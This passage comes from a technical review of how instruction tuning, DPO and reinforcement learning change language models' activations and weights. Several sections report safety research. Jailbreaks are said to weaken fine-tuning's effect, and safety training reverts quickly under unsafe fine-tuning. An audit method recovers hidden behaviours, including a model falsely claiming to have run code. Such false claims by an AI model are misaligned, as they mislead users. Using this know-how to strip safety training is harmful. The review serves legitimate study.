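The percentages combine all 32 layers, and the results for separate groups of layers don't clearly locate the changes. The word "programming" became more common in Vicuna's concept descriptions in layers 5 to 8 and 13 to 20, but less common in layers 9 to 12 and 21 to 32.

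The 300 directions account for only 22.5% of the variation in the neuron vectors, and in the middle layers ChatGPT could name a concept for about 60% of the directions. Some of its labels are doubtful. For example, it gave the label "occupations/jobs" to a list from Vicuna's last layer in which "juror" and "investor" appeared with "compressor", "tremor", "flavor" and "scissor", all words ending in "-or".

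Despite these problems, the idea that instruction tuning changes stored knowledge only slightly is consistent with comparisons of model outputs. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites work by Lin and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic words, such as transitions, while the factual content comes from the untuned model.

### Late layers on web text and on instructions

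Whether the late layers of two models look different can depend on the text they process. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. They ran the same texts through both models and took the vector of each text's last token at each layer. For each text, they found the ten others with the most similar vectors in each model and counted how many appeared in both lists. A text with seven matches scores 0.7, and the score for a pair of layers is the average over all texts. With 2,048 texts, random neighbours would give a score of about 0.005.

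On web text, layers at the same depth in the two models were similar throughout. On prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, the later layers were much less similar. The BERT studies also found larger changes on text from the fine-tuning task than on general text.

Wolfram and Schein offer two possible explanations. Late layers may carry out the functions that instruction tuning targets, while both models still need the early layers for grammar and parsing the input. Alternatively, the developers may have trained only the late layers. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's could show whether they did.

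Their choice of the last token may also contribute. After a news excerpt, both models are likely to predict a similar next word. After an instruction, the tuned model is about to begin an answer, while the base model may continue the prompt. Layers close to the output would then differ even if both models had processed the instruction the same way.

In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) found a related pattern when they compared attention in LLaMA with attention in Vicuna and Alpaca, another instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their baseline was the difference between two releases of Vicuna-13B trained on the same data in nearly the same way. On plain sentences, only one of the four tuned models, Vicuna-13B, differed from LLaMA by more than this baseline.

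They then put a request such as "Please translate this sentence into German:" before each sentence and measured how much it changed attention among the sentence's own words. The request changed attention in all the models. The effect weakened in the deeper layers of LLaMA but grew stronger in those of the tuned models. Five random words in place of the request did not have this effect.

These late-layer results are compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding of instruction verbs in early layers. Wu and colleagues got their word pairs from the weights, while Gao, Wolfram and their co-workers measured what the models compute on particular inputs. A stronger response to "translate" in an early head can also change what the later layers compute.

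### Heads that carry the task

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used interventions to choose which attention heads to compare. A prompt can specify a task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or with demonstrations, such as Japan–Tokyo and Chile–Santiago. The researchers used about 50 simple tasks to look for the heads that carry the task under each kind of prompt.

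They first averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts the model had answered correctly. Next they gave the model a prompt that didn't specify the task, either by shuffling the answers in the demonstrations or by replacing the instruction with random tokens, Wikipedia text or an instruction for another task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the successful prompts and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They counted the 20 heads with the largest effects as the top heads.

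The sum of these 20 heads' average outputs is a "function vector" for the task. Davidson and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. In the best cases, a function vector derived from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no instruction or demonstrations.

Instructions and demonstrations shared only 7 of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. In the base models, the heads found only with instructions were on average several layers deeper than those found only with demonstrations, but in the tuned models the two groups were at almost the same depth. Because a head's layer is fixed, earlier heads must have replaced later ones among the top heads for instructions. This finding comes from a causal test and fits the early-layer result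 from Wu and colleagues.

Each head's effect is small, however. In Llama-3.1-8B, a top instruction head raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.3 percentage points before tuning and 0.7 after. For demonstration heads, the averages were 1.4 and 1.5 points. Information from instructions seems to be spread over more heads, so a list of 20 heads leaves out more of it.

The criterion for selecting attention heads also matters. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) selected heads whose output, converted into words, describes the task, and found that different ways of prompting did share these heads. Its experiments on 17 tasks attributed 10% to 90% of task performance to them.

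Most public pairs of base and instruction-tuned models show only the combined effect of several training stages. Davidson and colleagues studied the stages separately using OLMo 2, whose developers released a version after each one. Function vectors extracted from instructions became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, but their effectiveness hardly changed after the final reinforcement learning stage.

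However, supervised fine-tuning only raised the model's accuracy on the tasks with ordinary written instructions from 82% to 84%. The training seems to have changed how the model represents these instructions more than how well it follows them.

Davidson and colleagues also added function vectors from tuned models to their base models. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2, this raised accuracy nearly to the level the same vectors produced in the tuned models. The later layers of those base models could therefore already use the vectors, and tuning mainly improved how the model produced them. In the Llama-3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

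### The share of fine-tuning in one response

All these comparisons average over many prompts. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, introduced a measure for a single prompt, the "tuning contribution". It requires both models. At each layer of the fine-tuned model, one takes the current residual stream x and passes it through the fine-tuned layer and through the same layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pre-training part, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning part:

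new x = x + pre-training part + fine-tuning part.

Because the base and fine-tuned versions of a layer receive the same input, the fine-tuning part is zero wherever the layer hasn't changed. For example, a model might have two layers that each work on a single number x, which starts at 1. In the base model, layer 1 adds 1 × x and layer 2 adds 2 × x. Fine-tuning changes only layer 1, which now adds 1.5 × x.

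| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input in the fine-tuned model | 1 | 2.5 |
| Pre-training part | 1 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning part | 0.5 | 0 |
| Result | 2.5 | 7.5 |

TuCo sums each part over all the layers, at the prompt's last token only, then divides the size of the fine-tuning total by the sum of the sizes of both totals. Here that is 0.5 / (6 + 0.5), or about 8%.

The base model's final result would have been 6, so fine-tuning raised it by 1.5. Under TuCo, only 0.5 of this counts as fine-tuning. The other 1.0 is attributed to pre-training because it comes from the unchanged second layer, which doubles what it receives. TuCo therefore measures only the part of fine-tuning's effect that the changed layers add directly.

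The separate parts show which layers behave differently, but TuCo gives only the overall share. It also adds the vectors before measuring their size, so if a late layer removes what fine-tuning added earlier, the two cancel.

To test whether the fine-tuning part matters for behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 in every layer at once. Choosing the best factor for each subject in MMLU raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the model. On questions about personality and political or religious views, the factor that reduced agreement most lowered it by 3 to 25 points. These results are causal evidence that the fine-tuning part affects the output, but they don't show how much each layer contributes.

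TuCo was also higher for chat prompts than for web text. In eight of nine models, a random chat prompt scored higher than a random web excerpt at least 89% of the time. The exception was a Zephyr model, at 63%.

Nuti and colleagues then examined jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. TuCo fell when an attack added an optimised string of characters, translated the request into a language with little training data, or filled the prompt with examples of harmful answers. It also tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, which they interpret as a sign that jailbreaks work by weakening the effect of fine-tuning. However, that comparison mixed prompts with and without an attack string. In Llama 2 7B, harmful requests almost never succeeded without the string, so the lower TuCo of successful prompts may partly reflect the string's unusual text.

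## The size, sparsity and rank of the weight change

Measuring the weight difference, ΔW, doesn't require prompts, unlike most of the comparisons so far. Researchers usually summarise ΔW by how large the change is, how many weights it affects and how many independent directions it uses.

The relative change of a matrix is the Frobenius norm of ΔW divided by that of the original:

relative change = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖.

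If W has a norm of 50 and ΔW a norm of 5, training changed the matrix by 10%. Researchers measure how many weights changed by the share of entries in ΔW that aren't zero. Many papers instead report the share of weights that stayed the same, which they call "update sparsity".

Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes the shape of the change by writing the matrix as a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

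Each term measures how far the input points along the vector vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the singular value σᵢ, and adds that multiple of the vector uᵢ to the output. All these vectors have length 1, the v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The rank of ΔW is the number of singular values above zero, which is at most 4 for a LoRA update with r = 4. Auditors sometimes keep only the largest terms, a technique called SVD truncation.

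Rank counts a strong direction and a very weak one equally. Stable rank gives strong directions more weight:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. If the singular values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the rank is 4, but the stable rank is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 9, or about 1.33. The first direction accounts for 75% of the squared Frobenius norm.

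### How far each training stage moves the weights

Supervised fine-tuning usually changes the weights much more than later stages do. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports that, in OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning changed the attention and feed-forward matrices by 9.8%, DPO by 0.4% and reinforcement learning by 0.3%. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. Two supervised stages of Olmo 3 7B changed the weights by 15% and 16%, while the DPO and reinforcement learning stages of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr changed the weights by 0.04% to 0.15%.

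The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because Altaf averaged over attention and feed-forward matrices, while Shiromani compared norms for the whole model, including the embeddings. For the same OLMo 2 DPO stage, Altaf reports 0.4% and Shiromani reports 0.085%.

The size of the change also depends on the amount of training. Altaf measured changes of 1.2% to 12.7% in seven ordinary instruction-tuned releases. Three Qwen2.5 models specialised in code or mathematics, which had much more additional training, changed by 89% to 156%. In the mathematics model, the update was larger than the original weights.

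### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, which they define to include preference tuning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps. They concluded that reinforcement learning updates a small "subnetwork" of roughly 5% to 30% of the parameters.

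To test whether training only this subnetwork was enough, they repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. This time they froze every weight that had not changed in the first run. Average test scores rose slightly, from 40.3 to 41.9 for DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 for PRIME. The new models had the same values as the fully trained ones for 94.0% of their weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME.

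Those last figures are less impressive than they sound because the starting model already matches 81% of the weights in the released DPO model and 77% in the released PRIME model.

The same weights tend to change across runs. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated DPO with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

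They think that the training data matter more than the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a selection of its own answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO left less than 8% of the weights unchanged in Zephyr, which was trained on text less like its own output. In one comparison, removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model lowered the unchanged share only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.8%.

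The Zephyr figure is doubtful, however. Shiromani found that DPO left 26% of the model's weights exactly the same. Mukherjee's team reported a smaller share, although their more lenient test should have given a larger one. The two studies may have started from different checkpoints.

### How thresholds and rounding create sparsity

The size of the subnetwork depends on how large a difference must be to count as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the share of unchanged weights falls from 96% to 72% in one preference-tuned model and from 81% to 52% in one trained with reinforcement learning. Across the 12 models for which they report both tolerances, 12% to 50% of the weights changed by more than the smaller tolerance.

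Even an exact comparison can miss small changes. Developers usually release weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, the numbers it can represent are about 0.00012 apart. If training raises a weight from one of these numbers by 0.00005, which is less than half the gap, rounding returns it to its old value. At a learning rate of 0.000003, typical for reinforcement learning, Adam moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the weight would need about 20 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed.

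Some training programs keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates can accumulate. With this setup, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*) found that about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

Without the 32-bit copy, rounding discards each small step for good. In Shiromani's experiments without it, 36% to 99% of the weights never changed, depending mainly on the learning rate. The same problem left 77% to 98% of the weights unchanged in an early set of Altaf's runs. After Altaf switched to 32-bit weights, at most 0.001% were unchanged.

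The clearest evidence comes from Shiromani, who repeated the OLMo 2 DPO stage twice, each time with a 32-bit copy of the weights. After rounding to bfloat16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights matched the starting model, almost exactly the share in the released version. In Shiromani's other 32-bit runs, which used a small Qwen model, virtually every weight changed. So the zeros in the released update probably result from how the developers stored it, not from training leaving those weights unchanged.

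Rounding explains only part of the difference between training methods. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test that allows for the coarser spacing between large bfloat16 numbers, and still found that reinforcement learning changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, although the share of weights left unchanged in recent models was lower than in the earlier work. According to the summary in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), small training steps and the structure of the pretrained weights also contribute. The optimiser matters too, since *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain stochastic gradient descent produced sparser updates than AdamW, a common version of Adam.

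There is also evidence that learning itself is concentrated. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, estimated how sensitive a model's own responses are to each weight. Their measure, the diagonal Fisher information, is the average squared derivative of a response's log probability with respect to that weight:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(response) / ∂wᵢ)².

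They proved that the expected gradient for a weight can't exceed √Fᵢ times a factor that depends on the training signal. If that factor is moderate, insensitive weights receive small gradients. Before training Qwen3-1.7B, they selected the most sensitive 0.1% of its weights and froze the rest. Reinforcement learning on mathematics then achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and 99% when 5% of the weights were trainable. Random sets of the same size did substantially worse. Like the freezing experiments on BERT, this shows only where training can succeed.

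### Layers and kinds of matrix

Sparsity studies differ on which layers change most. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a similar share of weights changed in nearly every layer and matrix of two models, except for the rescaling parameters, which hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of the updates in the middle layers of 7-billion-parameter models, after both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Supervised training also substantially changed the output layer. Zhao, Gong and their co-workers found the largest weight change near the top of OLMo 2.

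These results can all be correct because the first two studies counted changed weights, while Zhao's measured the size of the change. The count also depends on how large each layer's weights were before fine-tuning, since bfloat16 numbers are further apart at larger values.

The change doesn't follow a simple rule across kinds of matrix either. *TopoTuner* (Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues, 2026) compared the structure of attention matrices before and after fine-tuning in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that the pattern of change depended on the model. In Altaf's supervised fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stable rank was 3% of its maximum in the query matrices and 25% in the value matrices. In SmolLM2-360M, it was below 5% in every kind of matrix.

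*Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) found a more regular pattern in image and satellite models. Feed-forward updates were spread over more directions than attention updates in all 38 combinations of model and dataset. It is uncertain whether this holds as consistently in language models.

### Comparing rank with noise

Mukherjee and colleagues also reported that reinforcement learning updates have 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. An update can have such a high rank without its changes being spread evenly over almost every direction, as Altaf shows by applying five measures to fine-tuning updates and to random matrices of the same shapes.

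The simplest measure of rank counts the singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. Another counts how many of the strongest directions are needed to make up 90% of the squared norm. Entropy effective rank is e raised to the entropy of the singular values, after they are scaled to sum to 1. The participation ratio is 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …), where pᵢ is direction i's share of the squared norm. Stable rank depends most on the strongest direction.

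The table gives each measure as a fraction of its maximum. The first column is for the four singular values in the earlier example, and the other columns are averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The random matrices are the differences between two untrained copies of the model.

| Measure | Values 3, 1, 1, 1 | Supervised update | Random matrices | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 1.00 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.976 |
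| Entropy effective rank | 0.87 | 0.816 | 0.928 | 0.846 |
| Directions for 90% of the squared norm | 0.75 | 0.541 | 0.716 | 0.590 |
| Participation ratio | 0.43 | 0.381 | 0.754 | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | 0.33 | 0.097 | 0.436 | 0.178 |

The update is only 2% below noise by the first measure but 78% below by stable rank, because it has a few strong directions and many weak ones. The baseline matters for stable rank too, since even a large random square matrix reaches only about a quarter of the maximum.

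Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of released models. The stable ranks of the weight changes were 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of random matrices. The most extreme values came from the DPO and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 2, where only 13% and 3% of the singular values, respectively, were larger than rounding alone could produce.

A low stable rank isn't a sign of instruction tuning, either. Training the same Qwen model on Wikipedia or computer code gave stable ranks of 0.093 and 0.094, almost the same as the 0.097 from instruction tuning. DPO gave 0.053 with real preferences and 0.055 when Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. The model trained on real preferences chose the better answer in 65% of new pairs, while the model trained on the partly swapped pairs performed at chance. Wikipedia text with the words shuffled gave the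 lowest stable rank, 0.042, and Altaf couldn't explain why.

Stable rank also cannot confirm that one model came from the other. The main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model turned out not to be the parent of the supervised version. Their weights were unrelated, with a cosine similarity of zero, but the difference between them had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the true update.

"Nearly full rank", as Mukherjee and colleagues put it, is a fair description of a count of singular values, but it doesn't mean that the update is diffuse. The same caution applies to the finding in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that capturing 90% of the squared norm of a full fine-tuning update takes a much higher rank than LoRA normally uses. Neither result undermines the case for LoRA, because a low-rank update can be enough to learn a task even if full fine-tuning doesn't produce one.

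The effective rank of a model's weight matrices can stay nearly the same whether an update improves the model or ruins it. This undermines the argument in *Timber* (2025) that post-training is superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of the full weight matrices. Altaf added random changes to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real post-training update in each matrix. Effective rank changed by 0.5%, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update changed effective rank by only 0.13%, and the resulting assistant scored 64.5%.

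### Leverage

Shiromani measures how much a weight change alters the model's output with "leverage", which compares the effect of an update with the average effect of random changes of the same size to the same starting model. A leverage of 1 means that the update has the same effect as the average random change.

The effect is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a small update,

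KL ≈ ½ × variance of the changes in the tokens' scores.

The scores are the numbers that the model converts into next-token probabilities, and the variance weights each token by its original probability. Suppose that "tea" and "coffee" are the only possible next tokens and are equally likely. Raising both scores by 0.1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the variance of the score changes is zero. Raising "tea" by 0.1 and lowering "coffee" by 0.1 gives a variance of 0.01 and a KL divergence of about 0.005. If random weight changes of the same size produce an average KL divergence of 0.00001, the leverage is 500.

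To apply this to a real update, Shiromani calculated how fast each token's score changes as the weights begin to move in the update's direction. This takes about as much computation as three ordinary passes through the model. The main results are averages over 51,000 tokens of web, chat, mathematics and code text.

| Stage | Updates measured | Relative weight change | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
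| Late stretches of pre-training | 2 | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 5 | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO | 3 | 0.07–0.11% | 410–665 |
| DPO | 4 | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 |

An update with higher leverage can still have a smaller total effect. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B, DPO had about 1,080 times the leverage of supervised fine-tuning, but the supervised update was 183 times as large. KL divergence grows approximately with the square of an update's size, and 183² is about 33,500. If random changes had similar effects at both starting points, supervised fine-tuning would therefore have changed the output about 30 times as much as DPO. This estimate is rough because the square approximation is less reliable for large updates.

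Leverage also varies within a single training method. In one supervised run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 267 to 35 as the relative weight change grew from 0.02% to 0.13%. When Shiromani compared supervised and DPO updates of about 0.1%, DPO had only two to four times the leverage. Much of the gap between the released stages may therefore reflect how far each stage moved the weights.

Leverage also depends on the training recipe. Two repeats of OLMo 2's DPO stage with the developers' settings had leverages of 1,447 and 1,504, close to the released model's 1,452. A simpler DPO recipe from the same starting point produced about a fifth of that leverage at the same distance. Shiromani traced most of the difference to the combination of a loss adjusted for response length and a large batch size.

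The sizes of individual weight changes are a poor guide to an update's effect. In a further test, Shiromani kept the size of every weight's change in the OLMo 2 DPO update but randomized its sign. The real update had about 1,000 times the effect of the scrambled one, although a map of the sizes of the changes would be identical for both.

The size of the weight change can't reliably distinguish a new skill from chance variation, either. Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (*Altair-Nidhogg*, 2026) fine-tuned a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. Adding examples of an extra skill to the training data changed the resulting weights only 1.0 to 1.1 times as much as changing the random seed.

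Leverage is more informative than size, but it measures how much the output changes, not whether it improves. It also depends on the text. The reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 had a leverage of 1,476 on mathematics and 112 on Wikipedia.

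## Small models whose abilities are known in advance

Measuring weights and activations shows how much fine-tuning changed a model, but not whether the model still has an ability it seems to have lost. This is hard to determine in a large language model because nobody can list everything it could do before fine-tuning. If the model gives a new kind of answer afterward, it may have learned something new, or it may be using an old ability that nobody had tested. Some researchers therefore build small models whose abilities they choose in advance.

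Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, made small models with known abilities in three ways. They used Tracr, a software library that converts a short program into transformer weights, to make models that could count how often a letter appears without any training. They also trained six-layer models with about 3 million parameters on strings from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that randomly expands symbols into longer sequences. For a more realistic test, they trained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

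### Abilities and wrappers

Each input to these models consists of an instruction, such as "count a", and the data to process. Jain and colleagues say that a model has the capability for an instruction if, for every input with that instruction, a linear classifier can read the correct answer from the activations at some layer. A model can therefore have a capability that never shows in its output.

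Suppose the model can already compute f(x), and fine-tuning teaches it to apply a further step g, so that it answers g(f(x)). The old capability is "strongly relevant" if this answer is right on every example of the new task, and only "weakly relevant" if it is right on the fine-tuning examples but wrong on others. When the researchers can trace g to specific components, usually in the later half of the model, they call it a "wrapper". Removing the wrapper should bring back the old behaviour.

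### Counting a different letter

In the main experiment, a grammar model that had learned to count several letters was fine-tuned for 10,000 steps to count only b. Some or all of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get those strings right by counting a's and adding one. This method gives the correct answer, 8, for a string with seven a's and eight b's, but it also gives 8 for a string with seven a's and three b's, where the correct answer is 3.

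Jain and colleagues varied the share of counting questions in pre-training that involved counting b. Before fine-tuning, the model counted b correctly 27.1% of the time when that share was 0.1%, and 99.9% of the time when it was 30%. They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table shows accuracy at counting b after fine-tuning, on strings where the shortcut fails. The low and medium rates are a hundredth and a tenth of the average rate in pre-training.

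| Fine-tuning strings that allow the shortcut | b rare in pre-training, low rate | b rare, medium rate | b common, medium rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Half | 23.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 80% | 8.9% | 85.7% | 100% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 19.6% |

On strings where the shortcut works, all three models in the bottom row scored at least 99.9%, so a test on similar data would have suggested that they could count b. The model that could already count b did not use the shortcut unless it worked on every training string. The others used it more when the learning rate was low.

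The old ability also seemed to disappear. In the model with rare b, the medium rate and the shortcut in every string, accuracy at counting a fell from 100% to 17.5% on strings without the shortcut.

### Looking for the old ability

To look for a wrapper, the researchers searched for neurons whose removal would help the model count a again. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by about −w × ∂L/∂w. If w is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.2, removing the weight should lower the loss on counting a by about 0.1. The researchers treated each row of a weight matrix as a neuron, ranked the neurons by the product w × ∂L/∂w, and removed the highest-ranked ones.

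When b was rare in pre-training and the model was fine-tuned at the low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a and reduced its accuracy at counting b. In a Tracr model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60%. That model still gave a variety of answers, so it wasn't always outputting one common number.

This is causal evidence that a few neurons were blocking the old answer. It is weaker evidence of where the new behaviour is located, because the search used the loss on the old task. Other components may also have contributed to counting b.

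Linear probes could usually still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned models' residual streams, and their accuracy varied across layers much as it had before fine-tuning. Accuracy fell only when b was rare and the learning rate was medium. The Tracr models' attention patterns were easier to interpret. The original model attended only to a. After fine-tuning on strings that all allowed the shortcut, it still attended to a and almost never to b, even though it had been fine-tuned to count b.

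Jain and colleagues also introduced "reverse fine-tuning", which trains the fine-tuned model on its original task again. If the ability returns quickly, fine-tuning probably left much of it in place. Their control was a model that had learned to count b and was learning to count a for the first time. It needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and did so only at the medium learning rate. Models that had often counted b in pre-training recovered the ability to count a in 100 to 1,000 steps, even at the low learning rate. Models that had rarely counted b took about 3,000 steps, a much smaller advantage over the control.

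The ability also survived an attempt to remove it. The researchers trained a model to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's, and it relearned the correct answers about as quickly as the other models did.

Another experiment imitated a jailbreak by giving the model three symbols that all meant "count". In pre-training, two of them appeared only in questions about *a*. Fine-tuning then used the third symbol to teach the model to count *b*. Afterwards, the model couldn't count *a* when the prompt used the third symbol, but did so perfectly with either of the other two if *b* had been common in pre-training.

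### Relearning plot twists

The TinyStories models had learned to write stories with requested features, such as dialogue or a twist. Jain and colleagues tried to remove twists by fine-tuning on stories without them. One variant added the label "twist" to stories that had no twist, and another replaced the label "foreshadowing" with "twist". They then trained each model on stories with twists again. The control was a model pre-trained on stories without twists.

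The table shows the percentage of generated stories with a twist, according to a GPT-3.5 classifier that was right on 92% of test stories.

| Attempt to remove twists | Learning rate | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | Medium | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering, false twist labels | Medium | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering, swapped labels | Medium | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
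| Filtering only | Low | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering, false twist labels | Low | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Filtering, swapped labels | Low | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control, no twists in pre-training | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Only the two models with false labels can be fairly compared with the control on speed, because the others were still writing many twists when retraining began. These two wrote twists as often as the control at the start, and more often after 30 and 300 steps. But nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories, in which case the difference between 56% and 31% is four stories.

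The loss on stories with twists is stronger evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, to a level the control never reached. Probes also detected twists almost as well as before fine-tuning.

### Where wrappers failed to appear

The wrapper account depends on a low learning rate and on an existing ability that helps with the new task. In the grammar models, Jain and colleagues' highest fine-tuning rate was about equal to the average rate in pre-training. When b had been rare, pruning at this rate revealed a wrapper only if every fine-tuning string allowed the shortcut. At the low rate, wrappers appeared whether or not the strings allowed it. When b had been common, the highest rate produced what they call an inhibitor, which suppressed the old ability, and pruning only partly restored it.

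Reverse fine-tuning revived the ability to count occurrences of "a" in grammar models, even after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate. It failed in Tracr models after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1, which had damaged the original mechanism.

The learning rate that counts as low also depends on the task. One Tracr model sorted the letters of a string in its first layer and read out the fifth-largest in its last. Fine-tuning it to return a letter of a different rank needed to change only the readout step. At a rate of 0.0001, the model kept the sorting step and reached 91.1% accuracy. At 0.001, a rate that had left the counting mechanism intact, fine-tuning distorted the sorting and accuracy was 28.5%.

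### Relearning in larger models

Work on larger models has mostly tested whether abilities and behaviours persist, rather than whether a few neurons are hiding them. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to give safe answers, then trained them on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its original level, however long the first stage had lasted. Likewise, when models were first trained on misaligned answers, a few steps on harmless data removed most of the bad behaviour.

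They then trained the models on the first kind of data again, starting from versions whose scores had returned to the original level. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned. This complicates the case for wrappers, because fine-tuned behaviour can also leave a hidden trace when later training reverses it. Fast relearning shows that something survived, but it isn't unique to abilities from pre-training.

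Researchers disagree about why behaviour reverts. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute it to the pre-training dataset being much larger than the alignment dataset. They prove, under certain assumptions, that if the pre-training data are k times as large, a little extra training worsens the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. In their experiments, models reverted more strongly when they were larger or had more pre-training. However, the proof treats the model as if it had learned all the data together, whereas fine-tuning comes after pre-training.

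In Huang and colleagues' theory, the pull backwards is stronger when the model's current outputs show a behaviour often and in a narrow range of forms. Consistent with this, their experiments found that models trained on safe answers that followed a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied answers, even when the later training was unrelated to safety. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale.

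Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned easy relearning into a test for hidden behaviour. They fine-tune a random share of the trainable weights on examples of the behaviour and calculate

recovered behaviour = score with some weights trainable / score with all of them trainable.

High recovery suggests the model needed to learn little. One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. A large earlier search had found prompts that triggered this behaviour but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, recovery was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Training all the weights removed the difference.

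In models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the method also distinguished those with deliberately hidden behaviours from controls, but Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. It also doesn't locate the behaviour, because it chooses weights at random.

*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) comes closer to showing where fine-tuning changes a model. It compared several fine-tunes of the same base model and selected the 1% of activation channels most associated with each ability. In the Llama 2 family, the channels selected for mathematics, science and code in English overlapped heavily. The overlap could mean that fine-tuning reuses existing channels, or that some channels change in almost any fine-tune.

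### Whether fine-tuning can add an ability

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the strongest position against new abilities, arguing that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pre-training did not provide. Its evidence is that a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples matched OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning. The model probably didn't learn to reason from so few examples alone, but one case in which fine-tuning drew on existing abilities doesn't show that it can never create new ones.

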